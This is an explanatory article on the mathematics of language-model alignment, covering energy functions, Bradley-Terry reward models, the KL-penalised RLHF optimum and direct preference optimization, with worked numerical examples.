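# Reward models, energy functions and implicit preferences in aligned language models

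## What are an energy function, a reward model and a preference model?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers of chat assistants train one to predict the next word of web pages, books and other documents, then tune it on human judgements about which answers are better. They call this second stage alignment.

Researchers can describe a model tuned this way as a *policy*, an *energy function* or a *reward function*. A policy gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. An energy function gives each response a score, with lower scores for more probable responses. A reward function gives higher scores to better responses. The terms come partly from physics and partly from the economics of choice. Under certain assumptions, researchers can calculate the other two descriptions from any one of them, and they use these conversions to investigate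 which behaviour the model's reward function scores highly.

### Probability, one token at a time

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "learning", which may be a single token or may split into "learn" and "-ing". Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Meta's Llama 3 has about 128,000.

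Given a prompt x and the part of the response written so far, the network computes one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total turns these numbers into probabilities. The program draws a token, appends it, and repeats until it draws a special token that ends the response. The probability of a whole response y, made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, is the product of the steps:

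π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

If a response has three tokens (counting the end token) and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 in turn, the response has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. Models that work this way are *autoregressive*. The network never scores the response as a whole.

### Energy and the Boltzmann distribution

An energy-based model starts from the whole response. Its energy function E(x, y) takes in the prompt and the complete text at once and returns a single number, which may be positive or negative and need not resemble a probability. LeCun, Chopra and colleagues (2006), in *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning*, describe the energy as a measure of compatibility: low when the answer fits the input, high when it does not. The *Boltzmann distribution* (or Gibbs distribution) turns energies into probabilities:

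π(y | x) = exp(−E(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

Here τ is the *temperature*, a positive constant, and Z(x) is the *partition function*, the sum of exp(−E(x, y′)/τ) over every possible response y′. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Zeng and colleagues illustrate preference data with the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The energies below are invented and assume that only three replies exist.

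| Reply | Energy | Probability at τ = 0.5 | at τ = 1 | at τ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology with a reason and a new date | 1 | 88% | 71% | 44% |
| New date only | 2 | 12% | 26% | 35% |
| "I was busy" | 4 | 0.2% | 4% | 21% |

At τ = 1 the three exponentials are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.018, so Z is 0.521, and 0.368/0.521 gives the 71% in the first row. Cooling the system piles probability onto the lowest energy, and heating it evens the replies out. (The temperature setting in chat software does this to the logits of one token at a time, which in general is not the same as changing the temperature of the distribution over whole responses.)

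Adding 10 to all three energies would not change the probabilities in the table, because the extra factor appears in both the numerator and Z and cancels. Energies therefore have no natural zero, and only the differences between them matter. At temperature 1, the log-probabilities of two responses differ by the same amount as their energies, so comparing the responses doesn't require knowing Z.

An ordinary language model already fits this definition. If E(x, y) = −log π(y | x) and τ = 1, then Z is exactly 1. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman, 2019) and *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text* (2020) both treat autoregressive models as a special case of energy-based models. Taking the negative logarithm of a policy gives an energy, but converting an energy into a policy is harder.

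### The cost of the partition function

An autoregressive model also divides by a sum at every step, but only over the vocabulary. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,096 tokens and generated 40 tokens at a time. A model that normalises token by token adds up 50,096 terms 40 times, about two million in all, which is routine for modern hardware. The partition function for the whole passage has one term for every possible passage, which makes 50,096 to the power of 40, or roughly 10¹⁸⁸ terms. In general, the number of terms grows as V^T, for a vocabulary of size V and a response of length T.

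Sampling from an energy-based model is also hard. Any distribution over token sequences can be split into next-token probabilities, as Dai and Du (2026) point out in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, but for an energy-based model each of those probabilities requires a sum over every possible continuation of the text, which is as hard as computing Z. An autoregressive network avoids this sum because it has learned to output the next-token probabilities directly. The usual alternative for energy-based models is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts from some text and changes it at random over many steps until the results resemble draws from the distribution. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) note in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* that such samplers are hard to run in parallel, and that in practice nobody runs them to convergence.

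LeCun and colleagues thought that normalising energies was often not worth the trouble. If a robot must steer left or right, the correct action needs the lowest energy, but how much higher the other energies are does not matter. However, energies from separately trained models come in arbitrary units, so simply adding them together does not work. LeCun and colleagues thought the only consistent way to calibrate them was to turn them into a normalised distribution.

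Deng and colleagues found a compromise. They kept a fixed language model, here written π_ref, and learned only a correction to it:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(−E(x, y)) / Z(x)

This is a *residual* energy-based model. Its partition function is the average of exp(−E) over responses drawn from π_ref, so a few hundred samples can yield an estimate when computing the exact sum is infeasible. To generate text, the program draws a batch of candidates from π_ref and picks one with probability proportional to exp(−E). The energy network learns to distinguish human text from the language model's text by assigning lower energy to human text. On a corpus of news and another of fiction, the corrected model predicted real text better than purely autoregressive baselines, and human judges preferred its output. The same formula, with a reward in place of the negative energy, describes the ideal outcome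 of tuning on human feedback.

### From Boltzmann machines to text

The physics entered machine learning through networks of simple on–off units. In 1982, John Hopfield showed that each state of such a network has an energy and that the network settles into a local minimum of it. In *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines* (1985), Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski made the units random. Each unit switches on with a probability that depends on how much this would lower the network's energy, so the network can escape a poor minimum, and in the long run its states follow the Boltzmann distribution. Their learning rule adjusts each connection by the difference between how often its two units are on together when the data fix the visible units and how often they are on together when the network runs freely. They called the algorithm "very slow". The 2006 tutorial widened the idea to any function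 that scores compatibility, normalised or not. Energy-based models of text go back at least to work by Rosenfeld and colleagues in 2001, but they were not seriously used alongside neural language models until around 2019 to 2021. In experiments on synthetic strings of 30 binary digits, Parshakova and colleagues trained an autoregressive model to imitate an energy-based one, whose unnormalised score they interpreted as a reward. Because a policy that only maximises the expected score tends to put all its probability on a few sequences, they trained theirs to match the whole distribution.

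### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry model

A *reward model* is a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number, r(x, y), which is higher for better responses. Its negative, −r(x, y), is an energy function, which is why Blondel and colleagues use the letter R for both. Reward models are distinguished by their training data. The partition function makes it hard to fit an energy function to examples of good text, so developers commonly fit reward models to comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to one prompt and marks the better one.

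To learn a number from such marks, they need a *preference model*, a rule that converts two rewards into the probability that a person picks one response over the other. Nearly all the work on language models uses the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Equal rewards give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

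The middle expression is a Boltzmann distribution at temperature 1 over two responses, with energies −r₁ and −r₂, so its partition function has only two terms. In the late-assignment example, the replies' energies of 1, 2 and 4 correspond to rewards of −1, −2 and −4. Removing "I was busy" and rescaling the remaining 71% and 26% to total 100% gives the apology 73%, which is what Bradley–Terry predicts for a reward gap of 1. A unit in a Boltzmann machine switches according to the same logistic curve, applied to the energies of "on" and "off". Developers avoid summing the 10¹⁸⁸ terms by asking about two responses at a time.

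Zeng and colleagues trace the Bradley–Terry curve to discrete choice theory, which researchers first applied to how people tell sensory stimuli apart and choose between ways of travelling through a city. Suppose a person perceives the reward of each option plus some random error, and picks the option with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like with a longer right tail, the choice probabilities are exactly those of Bradley–Terry. In this model, r represents a stable opinion, and disagreement between labelers is noise around it.

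That is a strong assumption. If 73% of people prefer the apology to the bare date, and 88% prefer the bare date to "I was busy", the model implies that 95% must prefer the apology to "I was busy". If a majority preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward function could fit those preferences. The comparisons also don't determine the reward's zero point, since adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change any prediction. To make the rewards for a prompt unique, someone has to set the value for one response by hand.

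Training the reward model means choosing weights that make the recorded choices probable. For a pair in which the labeler chose y_w over y_l, the loss is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). The loss is 0.31 if the model scores y_w 1 point higher than y_l and 1.31 if it scores y_w 1 point lower, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly have the most influence on the weights.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

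The standard way to use such a reward is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied a three-step version to OpenAI's GPT-3.

1. Labelers write good responses to prompts, and the developers train the model to imitate them. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used some 13,000 prompts here. The result serves as the reference model, π_ref.
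2. Labelers rank several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model to the rankings. This step used 33,000 prompts.
3. The model answers a further set of prompts (31,000 in this case), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable.

In 85% of comparisons, labelers preferred the largest tuned model's output to that of the original GPT-3 of the same size. They even preferred the output of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the untuned model with 175 billion.

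In the last step, developers subtract a penalty from the reward for distance from π_ref. They do this because most of the comparisons in the second step involved text from the model that had only learned to imitate. The reward model was therefore trained on little text of a very different kind, and a policy that moves far enough from π_ref may produce nonsense that scores highly. The distance is measured by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is the average, over responses drawn from the tuned model, of the logarithm of the ratio of the tuned model's probability for the response to the reference model's.

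KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), summed over all responses y

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, positive otherwise, and infinite if the tuned model can produce a response to which the reference model assigns zero probability. It also depends on the direction of measurement. The divergence of a 73–27 split between two responses from a 50–50 split is 0.111, while the divergence of 50–50 from 73–27 is 0.120. Ackley and colleagues had trained Boltzmann machines to minimise the same quantity, but averaged over the data instead of the model's own output.

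With the penalty, the policy maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. If two responses have rewards 1 and 0, the reference model splits 50–50 between them, and β = 1, then keeping that split scores 0.50. Always giving the better response has a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.69, for a total of 0.31. The best split is 73–27, which scores 0.62. It matches the Bradley–Terry figure because the ideal policy is itself a Boltzmann distribution with β as the temperature.

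Ouyang and colleagues say the preferences in their model are mostly those of their labelers and researchers, not "human values" in any broader sense. The reward model that recorded those preferences is a training tool. Users interact with the policy, which outputs next-token probabilities and no explicit reward, and some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), never build a separate reward model. If a policy, an energy function and a reward can be converted into one another, the reward scores should be recoverable from the policy's probabilities. This raises the question of whether a tuned model contains a description of its own preferences.

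## Why is the ideal RLHF model an energy-based model?

The 73–27 split that maximised the penalised reward in the two-response example is one case of a general result. For every prompt, reward function and reference model, the objective has an exact solution, which is a Boltzmann distribution. Tan and Hong point out in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) that this form follows from the objective, so it doesn't depend on the training algorithm.

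### Deriving the optimum

For one prompt x, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y) − β · Σ π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

with both sums running over all possible responses. A little algebra turns it into a single KL divergence.

1. Take −β outside both sums. What remains is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π/π_ref) − r/β.
2. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms combine into log( π / (π_ref · exp(r/β)) ). This looks like the log-ratio in a KL divergence, except that the values of π_ref · exp(r/β) don't add up to 1.
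3. Call their sum Z(x), and divide by it to get a proper distribution, π*. The logarithm becomes log(π/π*) − log Z(x).

The results are

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term of J is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only policy that maximizes J. For any other policy, J is lower by β times that policy's KL divergence from π*. The derivation assumes that rewards are finite, that β is above zero, and that π can be any distribution, chosen separately for each prompt.

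Lambert calls π* the "reward-tilted reference" in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training. The probability of each response under π* is its reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled.

### The two terms of the energy

Taking the negative logarithm of π* and dropping Z gives its energy at temperature 1:

E(x, y) = −log π_ref(y | x) − r(x, y)/β

The reward is only one of the two terms. The other is low for text that the reference model already found likely, whether or not anyone wanted it. In the 73–27 example, the reference probabilities were equal and cancelled, which left the reward to decide everything. In general they don't cancel. Suppose that a prompt has three possible answers, with these invented values:

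| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Energy at β = 1 | π* at β = 10 | at β = 1 | at β = 0.5 | at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.51 | 57% | 28% | 7% | almost 0% |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.20 | 31% | 38% | 27% | 0.01% |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.30 | 12% | 34% | 66% | 99.99% |

At β = 1, the multipliers exp(r/β) are 1, 2.718 and 7.389. The products are 0.6, 0.815 and 0.739, which add up to Z = 2.154. Dividing by Z gives probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. C has the highest reward, but B is the most likely answer because it starts with three times C's probability, and C's extra point of reward multiplies its odds relative to B by only 2.7. C overtakes B once β falls below 0.91.

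The optimal policy scores 0.77 (the logarithm of 2.154) on the objective. The unchanged reference model scores 0.50, and a policy that always answers C scores 2 − log 10, or −0.30. At the optimum, the reward minus β · log(π*/π_ref) is 0.77 for each of the three answers, so shifting a little probability from one to another does not raise the score.

For real text the reference term can be very large. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has an energy of 139 before accounting for reward. With β = 0.05, a value Lambert mentions from one current training codebase, one point of reward is worth 20 units of energy. A response with a reference probability of 10⁻²⁰ needs a reward advantage of about 46β to become as likely under the tuned model as one whose reference probability is close to 1. A low energy in the tuned model can therefore mean that a response is ordinary, has a high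 reward, or some mixture of the two.

Because energies add, the same method works with any number of further terms. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (2023) defines the energy of text that must meet several requirements as the text's negative log-probability under the language model plus one penalty per requirement.

### Why training is still necessary

Blondel and colleagues describe an apparent paradox: researchers need reinforcement learning even though they can already write down the optimal policy. They need it because the formula scores responses but doesn't produce them. It is easy to compute that B is 0.815/0.739 = 1.10 times as likely as C, but drawing a response from π* runs into the sampling problem that all energy-based models of text share.

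For a small problem, rejection sampling can sample from the ideal model exactly. It drafts an answer from π_ref and accepts it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. At β = 1, it accepts A 14% of the time, B 37% of the time and C always. It accepts 29% of drafts overall, so each accepted answer takes about 3.4 drafts on average. As β falls towards zero, the average number of drafts approaches one divided by the reference probability of the best answer. That is ten drafts here, but a billion if the best answer has a probability of one in a billion. The method also requires knowing r_max.

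Developers instead train a network to imitate π*. By the formula for J, maximising the penalised reward over the policies a network can express is the same as minimising KL(π ‖ π*) over them. The training program draws responses from the network, computes their rewards and their log-probabilities under π and π_ref, and adjusts the weights. It doesn't have to compute log Z, because log Z adds the same constant to every policy's score. Blondel and colleagues call this *distilling* an energy-based model into an autoregressive one, which means training the second model to reproduce the first one's behaviour.

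In principle the imitation can be perfect, but only if each logit reflects how its token affects the rest of the response. In practice the network makes errors. Blondel and colleagues prove that if no logit is off by more than ε and responses have at most T tokens, the divergence from π* is at most 2Tε. For 500 tokens and errors of up to 0.01, this bound is 10, which is a weak guarantee. They also show that a transformer can make ε as small as desired, but their proof requires the network's width to grow with the vocabulary.

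### Earlier models of the same form

Researchers working on text generation had already multiplied a language model's probabilities by an exponential correction. The residual energy-based model of Deng and colleagues is one example, although its correction was not based on human preferences.

Parshakova and colleagues multiplied a language model's probability for each text y by exp(λ · φ(y)), where φ(y) lists features of the text and λ holds their weights, fitted to data. Their synthetic strings all contained a fixed pattern of digits, and one feature recorded whether the pattern was present. With 500 training strings, the policy distilled from the corrected model produced the pattern about 280 times as often as the original language model. With 20,000 strings, the original model had already learned the pattern, and the correction made almost no difference.

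In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) set target averages for the features φ and solved for the weights λ. A developer might require that every text be about sports and that half of the texts mention a female character. Among the distributions that satisfy such constraints, they sought the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. This distribution is unique, and it again equals the original model times exp(λ · φ), or can be approximated by that form as closely as desired. To find λ, they sampled texts from the original model, weighted each by exp(λ · φ), and adjusted λ until the weighted averages matched the targets.

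In the three-answer example, the optimum for β = 1 (28% A, 38% B, 34% C) is also the distribution closest to the reference model among all those with an average reward of 1.06. Choosing β and choosing a target average reward are therefore two ways of specifying the same policy. A strict ban is an extreme case. If A is unacceptable, the closest distribution gives it zero probability and rescales the rest to 75% B and 25% C.

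Khalifa and colleagues then trained GPT-2 to imitate the target, but they measured the divergence in the opposite direction from RLHF, averaging over the target's texts instead of the network's own. Both divergences are zero for a perfect imitation, but they can differ for an imperfect one. If a network could never produce C, its best policy in RLHF's direction would be a 42–58 split between A and B, with a divergence of 0.42 from π*. In the other direction, the divergence would be infinite. A policy can therefore do well under RLHF while missing some good responses, as long as the responses it does give are good.

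### The reference model as a prior

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula for π* as Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Here the hypotheses are the possible responses, the prior is π_ref, and exp(r/β) takes the place of the probability of the evidence.

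Subtracting the highest reward from all the rewards leaves π* unchanged and keeps every evidence term at or below 1, so each can be read as a literal probability. For A, B and C at β = 1, the terms are then 0.14, 0.37 and 1. These are the rejection sampler's acceptance rates, and π* is the distribution of the answers it accepts. A smaller β lowers the rates for A and B, to 2% and 14% at β = 0.5. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the same range, from a modest update under a strong penalty to one that treats the evidence as absolute truth.

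On this reading, RLHF is a case of *variational inference*, which searches a family of simpler distributions for the one closest to a posterior distribution that can't be computed. Korbak and colleagues conclude that choosing the target distribution and approximating it are separate problems, so a badly behaved model may have had the wrong target or may have missed the right one. They also argue that RLHF works more because of the KL penalty than because of the pursuit of reward. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward is perfect and training has explored every possibility. Researchers had seen models lose fluency and diversity in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. Khalifa and colleagues' method gets comparable results by minimising a divergence, without maximising a reward in the usual sense.

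Critics of this reading see staying close to the original distribution as a workaround. They argue that a model answering a question once should give the answer that looks best, since choosing at random gains nothing. A developer who needs ten different drafts can reward each draft for differing from the others, which is a more direct way to get variety than staying close to web text. In their view, the penalty for departing from the original distribution is useful because it keeps the model exploring during training and slows changes to the policy enough for the reward model to keep up. The objection is stronger for a model that takes many steps in an environment, such as one that queries a search engine, because its developers want good decisions more than a faithful distribution.

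The disagreement depends largely on how far developers can trust the reward. If a reward model makes mistakes on unfamiliar text, it would be reckless to discard the information that the reference model adds. If the reward is reliable, the case for the prior is much weaker. Korbak and colleagues accept that in tasks like translation one may care only about the single best output, but they reply that a full distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most probable output is often poor. The critics do have a point about β, because developers set it themselves, whereas in ordinary Bayesian inference the data determine how strong the evidence is. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on such choices. In the example, a critic would want C every time and would see the 66% that goes to A and B at β = 1 as a sacrifice made for caution.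 Neither side would take B's lead over C to mean that B is the better answer.

Practice also departs from the theory. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Gao and colleagues found that, at a given KL distance, an explicit KL penalty raised the reward model's score without improving the true reward. Stopping training at a chosen KL distance worked about as well, but *Conditioning Predictive Models* expresses doubt that the Bayesian result holds for that method. The penalty can also change during a run, whereas the formula for π* describes the optimum for one fixed β. According to Lambert, the first application of RLHF to language models used a controller that raised or lowered β by up to 2% at each update to keep the KL divergence near a target.

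### What the energy form implies about tuned models

Tan and Hong use the formula to prove results about how tuned models behave. They report no experiments of their own, and each theorem depends on assumptions beyond the formula.

Their first set of results concerns a model that repeatedly moves from one state to another, for example by revising its own answer. They assume that the policy has exactly reached the optimum, and that the reward for moving from state f to state g is h(g) − h(f), where h measures quality. They also assume that the pretrained model is reversible, in the sense that f followed by g is about as common as g followed by f. Under these assumptions the tuned model satisfies *detailed balance*:

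log( T(g | f) / T(f | g) ) = V(f) − V(g)

Here T(g | f) is the probability of moving from f to g, and V is the energy of a single state, which combines quality, frequency in the data and the logarithm of Z. In the long run, moves from f to g are as common as moves from g to f, and the model visits each state with a probability proportional to exp(−V). Tan and Hong prove that the model's distribution over states never moves further from this long-run distribution. They also bound how long the model takes to reach low-energy states if the energy falls by some minimum amount per step on average.

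The reversibility assumption is hard to accept for raw text because questions come before their answers far more often than after them. Tan and Hong defend it for coarser states, such as topics. The assumption about rewards rules out any reward under which f improves on g, g on h, and h on f. The theorem is best understood as describing an idealised self-correcting model, and whether a particular chatbot resembles it is an empirical question.

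Developers often train reasoning models with *verifiable rewards*, where a program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. All correct responses then have the same multiplier, exp(1/β), so the optimum shifts probability from wrong responses to correct ones without changing the proportions within either group. If a model is right 20% of the time and β = 0.5, the optimal policy is right 65% of the time. Because only the accuracy changes, the divergence between the optimum and any policy on the way to it depends only on their accuracies. For accuracies of 65% and 20%, it is 0.47.

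Tan and Hong also calculate the path that training would follow if it could adjust every response's probability freely, using exact averages and a particular kind of update called the natural gradient. After training time t, the policy is

π_t(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) · (1 − e^(−βt))/β ) / Z_t(x)

The factor in front of r grows from 0 towards 1/β, so the path passes through the optimum for every larger β before it reaches the one for the intended β. This could help explain why average reward during RLHF grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, a pattern that Bai and colleagues found and that Korbak and colleagues listed as a gap in their theory. If rewards under π_ref follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the optimum for a given β raises the average reward by s²/β at a divergence of s²/(2β²), so the gain is exactly s times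 the square root of twice the divergence. Real networks share weights across prompts and learn from noisy samples, so they may not follow this path closely.

### Training without the penalty

With β = 0, the derivation fails at its first step because r/β is undefined. The best policy in the three-answer example is to answer C every time, but that would also be the best policy if the rewards were 0, 0 and 0.1, or −50, 1.9 and 2. We can therefore infer from it only that C scored highest. To recover the differences between rewards from an optimal policy, we need one that gives every answer some probability. With verifiable rewards, the objective doesn't even determine a single policy, because every policy that is always correct is optimal, however it divides its probability among the correct responses.

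Training always stops before such an optimum, but stopping early doesn't supply the missing β. As β approaches zero, the multiplier in Tan and Hong's path becomes exp(t · r), which keeps growing as training continues. The policy gives the three answers probabilities of 28%, 38% and 34% at t = 1, and 7%, 27% and 66% at t = 2. By t = 10 it answers C 99.99% of the time. The rewards are the same throughout, so inferring them from the policy also requires knowing how long the idealised training had run.

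Training without the KL penalty is now common. Lambert reports that the developers of the Chinese model GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work through a computer's command line, Lambert's team found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and settled on β = 0. Developers can omit the penalty partly because a program that checks answers is much harder to exploit than a learned reward model. In long tasks with many tool calls, they worry more about the gap between the policy being trained and the slightly different version that generated the data, so they limit that gap instead.

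These successes weaken Korbak and colleagues' case that the KL term accounts for the success of RLHF, at least for rewards that a program can check, but they don't show that the reference model no longer matters. Lambert cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues showing that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs tends to find, among the many policies that solve a new task, ones close in KL divergence to the original. Tan and Hong's path does this exactly for verifiable rewards, because without a KL penalty it approaches the reference model restricted to correct responses. A model trained this way still keeps much of its starting distribution, but its objective has no β to set the trade-off between log-probability and reward.

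## How does direct preference optimization make a language model its own reward model?

For any fixed β above zero, we can rearrange the formula for the ideal RLHF policy to calculate the reward from that policy and the reference model, up to one unknown constant per prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, turned this into a training method, DPO, which fits a policy to human comparisons in a single stage, without reinforcement learning. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

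### Turning the optimum into a loss

The ideal policy is π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The first term needs only the probabilities that two networks assign to one response. The second contains the partition function, which is far too large to compute. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β · log Z(x) occurs in both rewards and cancels:

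P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β · log( π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x) ) − β · log( π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) ) )

This formula predicts human choices from a policy. DPO puts the network in training, π, in place of π*, and adjusts its weights to make the recorded choices probable. Writing r̂(x, y) for β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), the loss for one pair is

−log σ( r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) )

This is the ordinary loss for a reward model, except that the score r̂, called the *implicit reward*, comes from the policy's own probabilities.

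The three-answer example, with its reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, shows that the inversion works.

| Answer | True reward | log(π*/π_ref) at β = 1 | log(π*/π_ref) at β = 0.5 | Implicit reward at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.77 | −2.11 | −1.06 |
| B | 1 | 0.23 | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| C | 2 | 1.23 | 1.89 | 0.94 |

At β = 1 the log-ratios are the implicit rewards, and they are 1 apart, like the true rewards. At β = 0.5 the log-ratios are 2 apart, and multiplying by β restores the gaps of 1. Each implicit reward is lower than the true reward by β · log Z, which is 0.77 in the first case and 1.06 in the second. Without dividing by π_ref, we would rank B and C wrongly at β = 1, because the ideal policy π* gives B more probability even though C has the higher true reward.

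### What one training step does

The gradient of the loss is

−β · σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) · ( ∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x) )

Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, so the last bracket raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The σ factor makes the step larger the more the implicit reward favors the rejected response. Training usually starts from a copy of the reference model, where all implicit rewards are 0 and the factor is 0.5. The factor falls to 0.05 when the preferred response's implicit reward is 3 points higher than the rejected one's, and rises to 0.95 when it is 3 points lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could cause the model to degenerate.

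Suppose many people compare C with B and 73% prefer C, as a reward gap of 1 implies. If the current implicit gap is g, the votes for C widen it with a total force proportional to 0.73 · σ(−g), and the votes for B narrow it with a total force proportional to 0.27 · σ(g). These forces balance when g = 1, the true gap. This is why Lambert stresses that DPO learns a reward model at its core, even though it looks like a way to train a policy.

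In their first experiments, Rafailov and colleagues had models continue film reviews and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Over 22 training runs, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at each KL distance, even when PPO could use the classifier's own scores. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above the human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. Lambert reports that several later controlled studies put reinforcement learning slightly ahead. A common explanation is that DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, often written by other models, while reinforcement learning scores the policy's own current output.

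### One implicit reward per class

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt: r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x). Equivalent rewards predict the same human choices and have the same optimal policy. The researchers prove that every class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member of the form β · log(π/π_ref).

1. To find such a member, take any reward in the class and subtract β · log Z(x). By the inversion formula, what remains is β · log(π*/π_ref).
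2. To see that there is only one, suppose that two members of this form, with policies π and π′, differ by f(x). Then π′ equals π multiplied by exp(f(x)/β). The probabilities of each policy add up to 1, so the multiplier is 1 and f(x) is 0.

The chosen member is the one for which the sum of π_ref · exp(r/β) over all responses is 1. With the implicit rewards at β = 1, the sum is 0.6 × 0.464 + 0.3 × 1.262 + 0.1 × 3.430 = 1. Under this choice, a response with an implicit reward of 0 is as probable after tuning as before. A's −0.77 shows only that tuning moved probability from A to better responses, so A could still be a good answer.

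The proof relies on the assumptions behind π* (rewards are finite, β is above zero and the policy can be any distribution over responses). It also assumes that the reference model gives every response some probability. A real network may be unable to express the required policy, and a finite dataset may leave several policies with the same loss. To connect the reward to people's preferences, we also need the Bradley–Terry model or the Plackett–Luce model, which extends it to rankings of several responses.

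The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that human choices are equally noisy for every prompt. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that comparisons reveal only the reward gap divided by the noise. A gap of 1 on a clear question and a gap of 2 on a question with twice the noise both produce a 73–27 split. The implicit rewards for different prompts, which already have different zero points, may therefore also have different units.

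### Changing the loss changes the reward

Most preference datasets record one choice per pair, and a single vote has no opposing votes to balance it. The DPO loss then keeps falling as the implicit gap grows, with no finite minimum. This was the objection that led Azar and colleagues to identity preference optimization (IPO). As *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) summarises it, when one response wins almost every time, DPO overfits the data and the KL penalty stops having an effect. Under Bradley–Terry, a certain win requires an infinite reward gap, and dividing infinity by a larger β doesn't make it finite. IPO sets a target for the gap instead:

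( log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) − 1/(2β) )²

Multiplied by β, the target is an implicit reward gap of exactly one half, and the loss rises again if the policy overshoots.

The reward behind this loss is also different. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives a general solution in which IPO's ideal policy is again π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z, but r is now the average probability that the response beats an alternative drawn from some comparison distribution, so it always lies between 0 and 1. If the alternatives come from the reference model, the rewards of A, B and C are 0.39, 0.62 and 0.80, and the ideal policy at β = 1 gives them 53%, 33% and 13%. The ranking is the same as before, but the same β keeps the policy much closer to the reference model. A fixed gap can also be too small to change which answer is more likely. *Preference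 Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that if the rejected response's log-probability under the reference model is more than 1/(2β) higher than the preferred response's, a policy with zero IPO loss still makes the rejected response more likely.

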